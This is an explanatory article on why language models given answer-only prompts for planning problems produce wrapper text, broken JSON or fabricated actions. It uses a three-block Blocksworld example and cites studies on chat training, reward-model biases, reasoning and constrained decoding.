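# Format failures and hallucination when language models must output only a planning answer

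## What is a model being asked for when it is told to output only the answer?

An answer-only prompt tells a large language model to return only a result. The result may be a number, a list of actions, or an object in JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange named values. Developers write such prompts because another program will read the reply. *PreFlect* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that review their plans before acting, uses a typical instruction in one of its prompts: "Return ONLY the JSON object, no other text."

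Models do not always follow the instruction to output only the answer. A reply may open with an explanation, omit a bracket, or be correctly formatted but name an action that does not exist. These failures have different remedies. Planning problems are useful for distinguishing them because a program can check a plan step by step, without anyone having to judge whether it looks right.

### From tokens to a parsed reply

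A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, sometimes a digit or a bracket. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the software picks an end marker or reaches a length limit. The answer is generated token by token like any other text. If the right answer is 6, the reply could open with `6` or `The`, and an instruction to output only the number works by making `6` more probable.

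Developers first train a model to continue text of all kinds. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that this training guarantees only a coherent continuation. Developers then give the model chat training, which uses example conversations and ratings of its replies to teach it to answer a request instead of extending it. This second stage shapes the length and layout of replies as well as their content, and most of it is meant to produce replies for human readers.

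The parser is the program that extracts the answer from the finished reply, and some parsers are stricter than others. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked for the capital of France and returned a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code fence, the rows of backticks that make a chat window display text as code. A parser that reads the whole reply as JSON rejects it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), a parser of this kind rejected 309 replies from the same model because they had prose before the JSON object. A parser that extracted only the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace would have accepted 308 of them.

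A lenient parser can also extract the wrong answer. For example, a parser that takes the first number in a reply would extract 3 instead of 6 from "With 3 blocks, the shortest plan has 6 actions".

### Three blocks

A planning problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. A plan is an ordered list of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, and a planner is a program that searches for one. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the types of object and the available actions, and a task file defines the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

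The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. One small problem in it goes like this:

```
start           goal

                 A
 C               B
 A    B          C
```

Block C is on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. In the standard version of the domain, there are four actions, and a block is clear when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

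- `pick-up X` lifts X from the table. X must be clear and the hand empty.
- `put-down X` sets X on the table. The hand must be holding X.
- `unstack X Y` lifts X off Y. X must be on Y and clear, and the hand must be empty.
- `stack X Y` sets X on Y. The hand must be holding X, and Y must be clear.

In PDDL the first of these looks roughly as follows, with `?x` standing for any block:

```
(:action pick-up
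  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The shortest plan has six actions:

1. `unstack C A`
2. `put-down C`
3. `pick-up B`
4. `stack B C`
5. `pick-up A`
6. `stack A B`

No plan can be shorter, because the hand must grasp and release all three blocks. A has to end up on B and B on C, so both must move, and C must move because it is sitting on A.

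Planning researchers call this arrangement the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s. Planners that finished one half of the goal before starting the other failed on it. A planner that puts A on B first has to take A off again before it can put B on C, and one that puts B on C first leaves A buried under both. Current language models can solve far larger problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks modelled on a planning competition, against 234 for the best conventional planner tested, and some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Those tasks accepted any valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and the paper says conventional planners keep a decisive advantage there.

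The correct length is six only if each use of one of the four actions counts as a step. If each whole move counts as a step, the length is three: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. Both conventions are in use. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) describes splitting a move into a grasp and a release, while the plans in *System-1.x* (2024) consist of whole moves such as "Move E from B to table". *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gives an example with three blocks on the table and an empty hand, and counts setting one block on another as a plan of length 1, although this would take two steps with the four actions above.

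A prompt that asks for "the number of steps" therefore has two defensible answers, and a model that replies `3` may have planned correctly. Valmeekam and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their prompts for optimal plans by stating that each pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack takes one minute.

### Two prompts and five failures

Suppose a developer describes the blocks, the rules and the goal, and then ends the prompt in one of two ways.

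- **The number prompt:** "Output only the number of actions in the shortest plan. Count each pick-up, put-down, stack and unstack as one action."
- **The list prompt:** "Output only the action list of a shortest plan, as a JSON object with one field, `plan`, that holds one string per action."

The correct reply is `6` to the number prompt and `{"plan": ["unstack C A", "put-down C", "pick-up B", "stack B C", "pick-up A", "stack A B"]}` to the list prompt. Both are planning answers, a term that covers plans and facts about them. Many planning tests require only facts. For example, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a benchmark with eight kinds of question, including which actions are possible in a given state and whether a given state is reachable.

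Replies to the two prompts can go wrong in five ways.

| Failure | Sample reply | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper text | `The shortest plan has 6 actions.` | A strict parser |
| Broken structure | `{"plan": ["unstack C A", "put-down C"` | Any JSON parser |
| Nonexistent action or object | `{"plan": ["move C table", "move B C", "move A B"]}` | A schema that lists the allowed actions, or a validator |
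| Failed precondition | `{"plan": ["pick-up B", "stack B C", "pick-up A", "stack A B"]}` | A validator |
| Well-formed wrong answer | `4`, or `{"plan": ["unstack C A", "put-down C", "pick-up A", "stack A B"]}` | For the list, a validator; for the number, a planner |

Wrapper text is any text around the requested answer, and the answer inside it may be right, as it is in the sample. Broken structure is worse because part of the answer may be missing. *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, describes a model that repeated its written reasoning in a loop until it reached its token limit, without producing valid JSON.

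After parsing, a schema check can test the object's contents. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have, and how much it catches depends on how much detail the developer includes. A schema that requires only a list of strings accepts `move C table`. With three blocks, the four actions can take only 18 forms (three each for `pick-up` and `put-down`, six each for `stack` and `unstack`), and a schema that lists all 18 rejects `move C table`, `stack A D` and the incomplete `stack A`. It still accepts `pick-up A` at any point in the plan, because it doesn't track where the blocks are.

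A validator is a program that keeps that record. It executes a plan step by step and reports whether each action is allowed and whether the goal is reached. In the failed-precondition sample from the table, it lifts B, sets it on C, and stops at the third action because A is underneath C and cannot be picked up. It executes all four actions in the last row, but B is still on the table at the end. That plan was executable, meaning that every action's preconditions held when its turn came, but it missed half the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues report these two outcomes separately, using a standard validator called VAL.

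Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made nearly the same division for simulated household robots in *Embodied Agent Interface*. Their categories are parsing errors, invented objects or actions, wrong numbers of arguments, actions that fail when the simulator runs them, and unmet goals. Most of the errors they saw occurred when the simulator ran the plan, so a parser and a schema check would not have caught them.

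A validator also cannot check whether a plan is the shortest possible, which the list prompt asked for. For example, one eight-action plan for the three blocks sets C on B, lifts it off again, puts it on the table and then continues as before. A validator accepts this plan because it is valid, even though it is not the shortest. Checking for that requires a planner that can compute the optimal length. The number prompt also requires such a planner, because a validator cannot execute an answer like `4`. Even a correct `6` does not show that the model had a correct plan, since many incorrect plans also have six actions.

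A single program often does several of these checks and returns one verdict. The validator that Debnath and colleagues wrote requires every line of the reply to parse as an action, every precondition to hold and the final state to satisfy the goal. It counts a miss on any of the three as a planning failure. They count refusals separately, whether the model returns an agreed "no plan" response or nothing at all. Valmeekam and colleagues changed their rule between versions of their study. At first they left out replies from which they could not extract a plan, so those replies did not affect a model's score. Later they marked them as incorrect, which lowered the score.

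### Asking for a format and enforcing one

Both prompts above only request a format. The request changes the probabilities of tokens but rules none of them out, so a reply can still begin with `The`. Constrained decoding enforces the format when the software picks each token, by blocking every token that would break the format, whatever probability the model gave it.

*Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) specifies the output format only in its prompts, which require a single JSON object with no extra fields and include an example. The system doesn't enforce a schema while the model writes, so its parser accepts fenced JSON and discards any prose before or after the object.

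Some output modes enforce more of the format than others. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide distinguishes an older JSON mode, which produces valid JSON of any shape, from a newer feature that also makes the reply follow the developer's schema. OpenAI says developers using the newer feature need not worry about a missing field or a value outside the allowed list. In the three-block example, JSON mode would prevent the missing bracket, and a schema with the 18 allowed strings would also exclude `move C table`. Neither would stop the model from picking up A while C is on top of it.

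The difference matters most when the model has good reason not to fill in the form. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, asked thirteen models to complete JSON fields about a social-media post, although the input gave no basis for filling them in. When the prompt merely requested the format, Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Usman then repeated the test on several open models with constrained decoding, which made a prose explanation impossible.

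### Fabrication

*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) follows earlier surveys in defining hallucination broadly, as fluent output that is factually wrong or missing from the source material. Under this definition, nearly every bad plan is a hallucination, so the term does not help distinguish one kind of failure from another.

Fabrication is narrower and means outputting a concrete value, object, action or state that the input doesn't support. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models transcribe Indian prescriptions, similarly counts an invented drug as a hallucination, but correct content in the wrong kind of container as only a structural error. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also puts unsupported facts in a separate category from misused tools and broken constraints.

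By this definition, `stack A D` is a fabrication because there is no block D. `move C table` is a milder fabrication because `move` was not among the four actions named in the prompt. The wrong count `4` is an ordinary mistake because the prompt contained everything needed to get 6. A failed precondition is harder to classify. A model that writes `pick-up A` too early may have invented a state in which A was clear or lost track of C, and the validator's report is the same in both cases.

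A fabricated answer can also be perfectly formatted. Suppose the number prompt leaves out where B is. If B stands on the table, the answer is 6, but if B starts on top of C, the shortest plan has 8 actions, because B must come off before C can move and then go back on. The prompt no longer determines the answer, yet a reply of `6` passes the parser and the schema check and looks the same as the correct answer to the original problem. To reply accurately, the model would have to point out that B's position is missing, which the number prompt doesn't allow.

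## Why do models add text they were told to leave out?

A perfect reply to the number prompt is `6` followed by the end marker. The model can add text before `6` if `The` or a code fence is more probable than `6`, or after it if the start of an explanation is more probable than the end marker. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can affect the same reply.

### Habits from chat training

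Chat models are trained to write for human readers, who often like an explanation. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much models write when a short reply is enough. Their 304 prompts include factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, requests for a single line of code, and vague messages that need only a short clarifying question. They sent the prompts to 76 models and counted the characters in each reply beyond the shortest sufficient answer.

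Results varied by model and type of request. Grok 4 Fast added a median of 153.5 characters to factual answers but only 1.5 to one-line code, while GPT-4.1 mini added 42 to factual answers and 155 to code. The excess on code came from headings, explanations and duplicated code blocks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy model overall, so brevity doesn't require a capable model. None of the prompts forbade extra text, so the benchmark measures how much models add by default, which an answer-only instruction would have to suppress. It may undercount what a strict parser would reject, because it excludes Markdown characters.

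Part of this default comes from how developers score replies during training. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then use its scores to train the chat model. If the reward model overrates some feature of a reply, the chat model learns to produce more of it.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, and chat models acting as judges, on pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, human annotators had chosen the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when the other reply had none. The reward models' preference for lists was fairly close to that of human raters. That preference is reasonable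 for text in a chat window but unhelpful when a program needs one number.

A preference in the reward model can strongly affect the chat model. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2024) in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. But not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models picked the right solution to a school maths problem over a wrong one. A DeBERTa model did so 83.7% of the time when the right solution was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the right solution was concise, one of them by 25 percentage points.

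Training can also favour longer replies even when people don't prefer them. *CAPE* (2025) cites findings by Fatemi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues about PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms. Both can spread the penalty for a wrong reply over its tokens. For example, a penalty of 1 comes to 0.1 per token in a ten-token reply and 0.01 in a hundred-token reply. Training therefore discourages long wrong replies less than short ones, such as a bare wrong number.

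Developers can instead train models to write shorter replies, although this may have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as the reply grew longer. The replies became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Neither side effect appeared when they ran the same training without the length penalty.

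Training a model on one narrow task also does not reliably stop it from giving chat-style replies to other inputs. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took models with no chat training and trained each on a single task, such as writing poems or solving school maths problems. The maths model still answered a request for tiramisu with a fairly normal recipe. A developer who fine-tunes a model on thousands of bare action lists may likewise get a chat-style reply to an unfamiliar input.

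Hewitt and colleagues also got chat-like answers from an untuned model by adjusting its token probabilities with three handwritten rules. One rule gradually raised the probability of the end marker, because untuned models tend to keep writing. Models therefore learn when to stop partly from chat training, and most of that training doesn't teach them to stop after one number.

### Banning the opener

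In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can drop openers and layout without changing the rest of its reply, as it could if they were only decoration. They added a short ban to each of 40 questions that call for a full explanation, such as how vaccines work. Different versions banned commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", a set of linking words such as "however", or a combination of these. A judge model then compared the replies with and without the ban and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

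All seven chat-trained models gave less thorough answers under the bans, with average losses of 14% to 48% depending on the model and the judge. Size did not help, as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters lost 34.7% and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion lost 25.9%. In a smaller analysis, replies under a ban kept only about half of the factual claims in the unrestricted replies. Ten human raters who did not know which replies had a ban also found a loss of content.

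Potraghloo and colleagues ran two more tests on three of the models. They applied the same bans to the base versions, which had no chat training. They also let the chat-trained versions answer freely and then rewrite the answer to obey the ban.

| Model | Change in thoroughness, chat-trained | Change in thoroughness, base | Length kept when answering under the ban | Length kept when writing freely, then rewriting |
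|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −17% | −11% | 52% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −26% | −8% | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −48% | +7% | 13% | 59% |

They conclude that chat training makes a model's ability to answer well depend on a few familiar layouts. When an instruction forbids part of a layout, the model gives a much shorter reply, even though it could write a full answer without that part.

The comparison with base models is clear for Qwen but less clear for Llama and Mistral. Without the word "the", the Llama base model lost 23% and the Mistral base model 24%, about as much as their chat-trained versions. The base models' ratings also had less room to fall, since they started around 6 out of 10 instead of 8 or 9. The rewriting test measured length on ten questions under two bans. Its prompt also told the model to stay comprehensive, which may account for some of the recovery.

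The switch happens early, since replies with and without a ban diverged within the first three tokens. In one example, Llama opened with a bold title without the ban and with a plain sentence under it. A simple linear predictor could also account for between 51% and 94% of the variation in reply length using only the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

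In one test, Potraghloo and colleagues used a prompt close to an answer-only one, telling the model not to begin with phrases such as "Certainly!" and to start directly with the first substantive sentence. Llama's answers became 17.6% less thorough and Qwen's 40.4%, and Qwen's average reply shrank from 448 words to 113. The researchers suggest that the opener triggers long, detailed answers. The models may also have treated "start directly" as a request to be brief.

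These results are limited evidence about why models add text, because the models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time and the study mainly measures what they left out. Shorter replies are worse for someone trying to understand vaccines, but they help when a program needs one number. However, Llama obeyed the ban on colons in only 65.8% of its replies because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:", a learned layout that overrode the explicit instruction.

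All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Writing as working space

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing out steps lets it store intermediate results. When the prompt asks for only a number, a model with no separate reasoning stage has to work out the answer, 6, before it writes anything. It can follow the format and risk a wrong number, or break the format by writing out the plan and counting the actions.

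The list prompt is less demanding in this respect because, by the time the model reaches `pick-up A`, it has already written that C went to the table and B went onto C.

Most of the evidence for this cause is indirect. Borisov and colleagues summarise a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), which found that models often use more words than necessary even when explicitly told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. Wordy answers tended to show signs of uncertainty and were often less accurate. This could be because harder questions lead models to write more, or because uncertainty leads them to add hedges.

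Other results again suggest that the extra text comes from habit. Borisov and colleagues also describe a test by Chiang and Lee (2024) in which the prompt already contained the answer to each question. Chat-trained models didn't need space to work anything out, but they still wrote long calculations and sometimes introduced errors by doing so.

Many newer models can reason in a separate stage before they reply, so they have space to work outside the reply. If a lack of space caused the extra text, this stage should reduce it. In the benchmark by Borisov and colleagues, GPT-5.2 averaged 86.8 extra characters without this stage and 89.8 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. But their questions were too easy to require much working, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the stage would reduce extra text on a hard planning problem.

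A calculation before the answer can help the model find it, which may be why the model writes one. That can't be why it adds a code fence, which contributes nothing to the calculation, or an explanation after the answer `6`, which comes too late to change the number.

### When reasoning crowds out a simple rule

In *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models followed simple instructions less reliably after reasoning step by step. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks, with and without a prompt to reason first, and scored only the final answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine several rules, some of which depend on others.

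Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of the 14 models in that comparison, and every model's score on ComplexBench. Some of the IFEval results:

| Model | Without step-by-step reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |

These models are old, and two of the strongest barely changed. Models with built-in reasoning also showed little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, about two points below DeepSeek-V3, and the two were nearly equal on ComplexBench. The large losses in the table may therefore not carry over to current models.

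Li, Yu and colleagues also read the replies in which reasoning had changed the result. In some, the model had added wrapper text in the form of a helpful remark that broke a rule, such as a comment after a reply that should have contained only a quotation. In others, reasoning improved the format, for instance by helping the model produce valid JSON. So reasoning could fix a missing bracket in a reply to the list prompt and also lead the model to add a sentence after the object.

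Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They measured how much weight the model gave the words stating the rules as it wrote its answer. In most cases, that weight was lower when the model had reasoned first. In the small Qwen model they analysed most closely, the average drop was larger when reasoning had led the model to break a rule.

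This evidence suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. Attention weights add up to one over all earlier tokens, so a long stretch of reasoning will usually reduce the share that goes to the prompt, even if the model still uses the rules. The larger drop in failed cases is harder to explain this way. But the length of the reasoning had no meaningful correlation with how well models followed the rules. If distance from the instruction were the main problem, models should have followed the rules less well after longer reasoning.

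IFEval is also an imperfect measure of wrapper text. The study used IFEval's looser scoring, which allows small deviations such as Markdown wrappers, so some replies scored as correct would fail in a strict parser.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. It combined 300 maths, science and common-sense questions with six kinds of rule, including a word limit, a required language, JSON format and a ban on commas. Six open reasoning models from 2025 followed the rule 15.6% of the time on average when it applied to their separate reasoning stage, and 57.3% when it applied to reasoning written out in their main reply. None ever produced its separate reasoning in JSON or in capital letters.

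The 57.3% is for a rule about written-out reasoning, with the final answer inside its own tags, so it is not a success rate for bare answers. If the developer's software receives only the main reply, the format of the separate reasoning doesn't affect parsing. The study does show that a model can follow a rule in one part of its output and ignore the same rule in another. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards reasoning models for correct final answers and puts little weight on the form of the reasoning.

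Models also followed the rules less often on question sets where their accuracy was lower. The correlation between accuracy and compliance averaged 0.78 across models, though each model's correlation is based on only five sets. If this carries over to planning, format failures will be most common on the hardest problems, and a test on easy ones will underestimate how often they occur.

### Instructions that say what not to do

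"No other text" is a negative instruction, and prompt-writing guides often recommend positive ones. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) ran a controlled test of a simple negative instruction on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts had an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured P0, the probability that the model would give that word, then added an instruction not to use it and drew 16 replies per prompt.

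The model used the forbidden word in 5% of replies when P0 was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. This curve fits the results:

```
probability of breaking the ban = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 - 2.76 × P0))
```

It gives about 5% when P0 is 0 and 45% when P0 is 1, so the ban fails more often when the forbidden word is more natural. The same may apply to openers and code fences, but this is an extrapolation because Rana tested only single words. If chat training has made a fence almost certain at the start of any reply that contains JSON, a ban on fences would be most likely to fail in the replies where the developer needs it.

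The popular explanation that naming a word makes a model more likely to write it accounts for only a minority of such failures. Banning a word raised its probability in 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, but also in 13% of those where it worked. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the probability by too little, and in the remaining third it had almost no effect. A general phrase such as "no other text" names no particular word, so this mechanism has less opportunity to operate than with "do not begin with 'Certainly!'".

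Rana also looked at attention, and the result doesn't fit easily with the explanation in *When Thinking Fails*. The model's attention to "Do not" and to the forbidden word was nearly the same whether the ban worked or failed. The two outcomes separated only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the model's internal state in the late layers with the state from a run without the ban, the forbidden word's probability changed, which is evidence that these layers carry the instruction's effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right about their own case, but low attention doesn't explain every ignored instruction.

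The experiment did not include positive wording, so it doesn't show whether "output only the number" works better than "do not write anything except the number".

Some prompts also contain conflicting instructions. A model with no separate reasoning stage cannot follow both "think step by step" and "output only the number", because any visible step breaks the second instruction. Kwon and colleagues avoided the conflict by asking for step-by-step thinking and reserving a pair of tags for the final answer. When a prompt contradicts itself, extra text is weak evidence that a model ignores instructions, because the model could not have followed both.

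### Inability or default behaviour?

A model might add text because it can't produce a bare answer, or because it can but other text starts out more probable. The evidence favours the second explanation for most wrapper text. Potraghloo and colleagues' models could write long answers without commas or "the" once they had a draft to rewrite. Li, Yu and colleagues had models review their own answers and correct them where necessary, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it scored without any reasoning. The same review lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score from 40.7% to 34.9%, so very small models may be unable to check their own answers.

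Failures in the separate reasoning stage look more like a real limitation. Kwon and colleagues told models that their reasoning had broken the rule and let them try again, but compliance stayed below 45% for every model. Fine-tuning on 238 examples raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance only from 11% to 27%. Further training raised it to 44%, but the model's accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%.

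A developer who wants to know the cause in a particular system could make several comparisons:

- **Supply the start of the reply.** If the software writes `{"plan": [` and the model continues correctly from there, the missing format was a default and not an inability. An opinion piece on the website of the publisher O'Reilly points out that the large commercial services usually don't allow this. Anthropic's did until its Claude 4.6 models. Developers can still do it with models they run themselves.
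- **Change the difficulty and keep the format.** With two blocks, then five, then ten, a need for working space should produce more text before the answer as the problems grow. A habitual opener should stay about the same.
- **Compare token probabilities.** Rana's method would show how far the instruction lowers the probability of `The` at the start of the reply. If it barely moves, the instruction had no effect. If it falls a long way and `The` still comes first, the habit was too strong. Many commercial services reveal few of these probabilities or none.
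- **Block the unwanted tokens.** *Don't Say It!* (2026) uses the word game Taboo to compare an instruction in the prompt with blocking the forbidden words during generation, and with changing the model's internal representations. In a planning test, a correct number after a blocked opener would point to habit. More wrong numbers would suggest that the model needed the text to work out the answer.

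Blocking can also remove text that the developer ought to see, such as the explanations that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in Usman's test.

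## How often does this happen, and what does it do to software that reads the reply?

The failure rate for answer-only prompts depends on the model, the exact prompt and the parser. A model can fail on every reply under one prompt and on almost none after a small change of wording, and a reply that breaks one parser may work with another. A published rate therefore means little unless all three are reported with it.

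### Correct answers in unreadable replies

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured correctness and format together. They gave 1,319 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under strict scoring, a reply counted only if it was valid JSON with two fields, `reasoning` and `answer`, and the number in `answer` was right. Under lenient scoring, a fallback parser looked for the right answer elsewhere in the reply.

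In the "naive" condition, the model received only the maths problem. GPT-4o got 84.3% of the problems right under lenient scoring and 0% under strict scoring, and the three smaller models also scored 0% under strict scoring. The prompt didn't mention JSON, so these zeros don't show that models disobey instructions.

The more informative condition used a short handwritten prompt that asked for a JSON object and named the two fields. GPT-4o now got 95.7% of the answers right, but its strict score was still 0% because it put the JSON inside Markdown code fences. Gemma 2 9B also added code fences, so none of its replies could be parsed, although 88.4% of its answers were right.

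Even this is a minor failure to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a JSON object and did not forbid fences, so someone reading the reply in a chat window would probably say that GPT-4o had followed the prompt. Two lines of code to strip the fence would have made nearly all of those replies usable. The 0% is due as much to a mismatch between the prompt and the parser as to the model.

Galeone and colleagues fixed the mismatch from the prompt's side, with a program called AloLab that rewrites the prompt automatically. It works in rounds:

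1. It sends a batch of practice problems to the model with the current prompt.
2. A checker records whether each reply is valid JSON and whether the answer is right.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the replies and lists the failures that keep recurring.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrites the prompt to address them, keeping what already works.

After three rewrites, AloLab keeps the version that scored best on a separate set of problems. For Gemma, the crucial addition was an instruction to output only a raw JSON object, without Markdown, code blocks or extra text. That rewrite raised Gemma's strict score on those problems from 0% to about 80%. The final test results below are averaged over five runs of AloLab.

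| Model | Handwritten JSON prompt | Constrained decoding, no prompt | Constrained decoding with a maths prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | not tested | not tested | 95.2% |

GPT-4o's 95.2% is almost the same as its 95.7% under lenient scoring, so dropping the fence barely affected its score. The two columns for constrained decoding look bad, but the prompt didn't describe the format the decoder was enforcing in either case, so they don't show how constrained decoding performs with a clear instruction.

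The paper seems to go too far in arguing that nobody could have written the crucial line without first seeing how the model behaved. Developers often forbid extra text as a matter of routine, as the prompt in *PreFlect* does, and a developer who looked at a single reply from GPT-4o would have seen the fence. The experiment does show that one missing line can make the difference between 0% and 95%.

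Other format failures were harder to fix. Galeone and colleagues also used MATH, a dataset of competition problems whose answers are often fractions or roots. In their handwritten prompt, they suggested writing these in LaTeX, a notation in which one half is `\frac{1}{2}`. But a backslash has a special meaning in JSON, so a model has to double each one, and Llama often didn't. Only 47.4% of its replies were valid JSON, and 8.5% were both valid and correct. AloLab requested plain text instead, such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`, which raised those figures to 77.9% and 39.0%. For plans, developers can likewise choose action names such as `pick-up A`, which contain no characters with a special meaning in JSON.

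AloLab was not fully reliable either. One of the five Qwen runs on GSM8K ended no better than the handwritten prompt, and two of the five on MATH produced LaTeX with doubled backslashes, which the answer checker didn't recognise. When the weaker Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompt for Llama, the average score on GSM8K fell from 84% to 61%, and three of the five runs stayed below 50%.

The lenient scores may also be unreliable. Llama's lenient score on MATH was 4.1% in the naive condition, yet its strict score was 40.0% with the rewritten prompts. The rewritten prompts may have helped it reason, but a tenfold difference suggests that the fallback parser also missed many correct answers in free text.

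### Newer models and a single number

Recent models do much better when the task is easy and the prompt is explicit. GitKraken's *Identify merge commit* is an item in a benchmark about Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code. The model receives a project's history and must report how many merge commits it contains, with the instruction "Output ONLY the number, nothing else." The correct reply is `1`.

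GitKraken ran the item on dozens of models available in mid-2026, most of them at several reasoning settings. Two of about 270 plain-text runs failed (0.7%). Grok 4.3, at its low reasoning setting, wrote `1` followed by two sentences of explanation. Inkling Small, with reasoning switched off, wrote `1` followed by a visible end marker. Both answers were right, and both models passed at their other settings. Every run of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed.

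This is one very easy question, run once per setting, so it can't give a reliable rate for any particular model. Finding the shortest plan for three blocks takes more work than counting one line in a log. But the result shows that most current models can write a bare number when told to.

GitKraken also ran the item with a JSON schema that required an object such as `{"count": 1}`, and about 30 runs failed. In about 20 of them, the service running the model rejected the request before the model could answer, because the service's JSON mode requires the word "json" in the prompt and this prompt didn't contain it. The remaining dozen or so were failures in the output itself, including empty replies, a bare `1` where the schema required an object, and `1{ "count": 1 }`, which contains the answer twice and isn't valid JSON. So a structured-output feature can introduce failures, at least when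 a developer uses it across many models and providers.

Models also break format more often when answers are longer. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest where school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The prompt asked for a list of answers, either as JSON or one per line without numbering, followed by an explanation. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each matched the required line format on 13 of the 14 tasks. GLM-5.2 matched it on 10, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9 and MiniMax M3 on only 2.

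The University of Waterloo's *Structured outputs only 75% accurate* (2026), a notice about research on AI in software development, gives a much worse figure. The 75% covers both syntax and content, so it does not mean that a parser would reject one reply in four. In one of GitKraken's runs, for example, GPT-OSS-20B returned `{"count":0}`, which is valid JSON but the wrong number.

### Crash, retry or skip

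Suppose a program sends the list prompt from the three-block example and the model replies with the correct six-action plan inside a code fence. Python's standard JSON parser fails at the first backtick with the error "Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)". If the program doesn't handle this error, it crashes.

The error message isn't much help in finding the cause. A correct plan inside a code fence triggers it, but GitKraken's records contain the same message for empty replies, and the parser would also produce it for a justified refusal, such as a reply that begins "I can't tell where block B is". To tell these cases apart, a developer has to save the reply itself.

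A crash in a chat application may affect only one user, but in a job that processes thousands of problems overnight, one bad reply early on can stop everything after it. Leading teams in the olympiad challenge wrote their results file as they went along, so that a run interrupted by a crash or timeout still left something to score.

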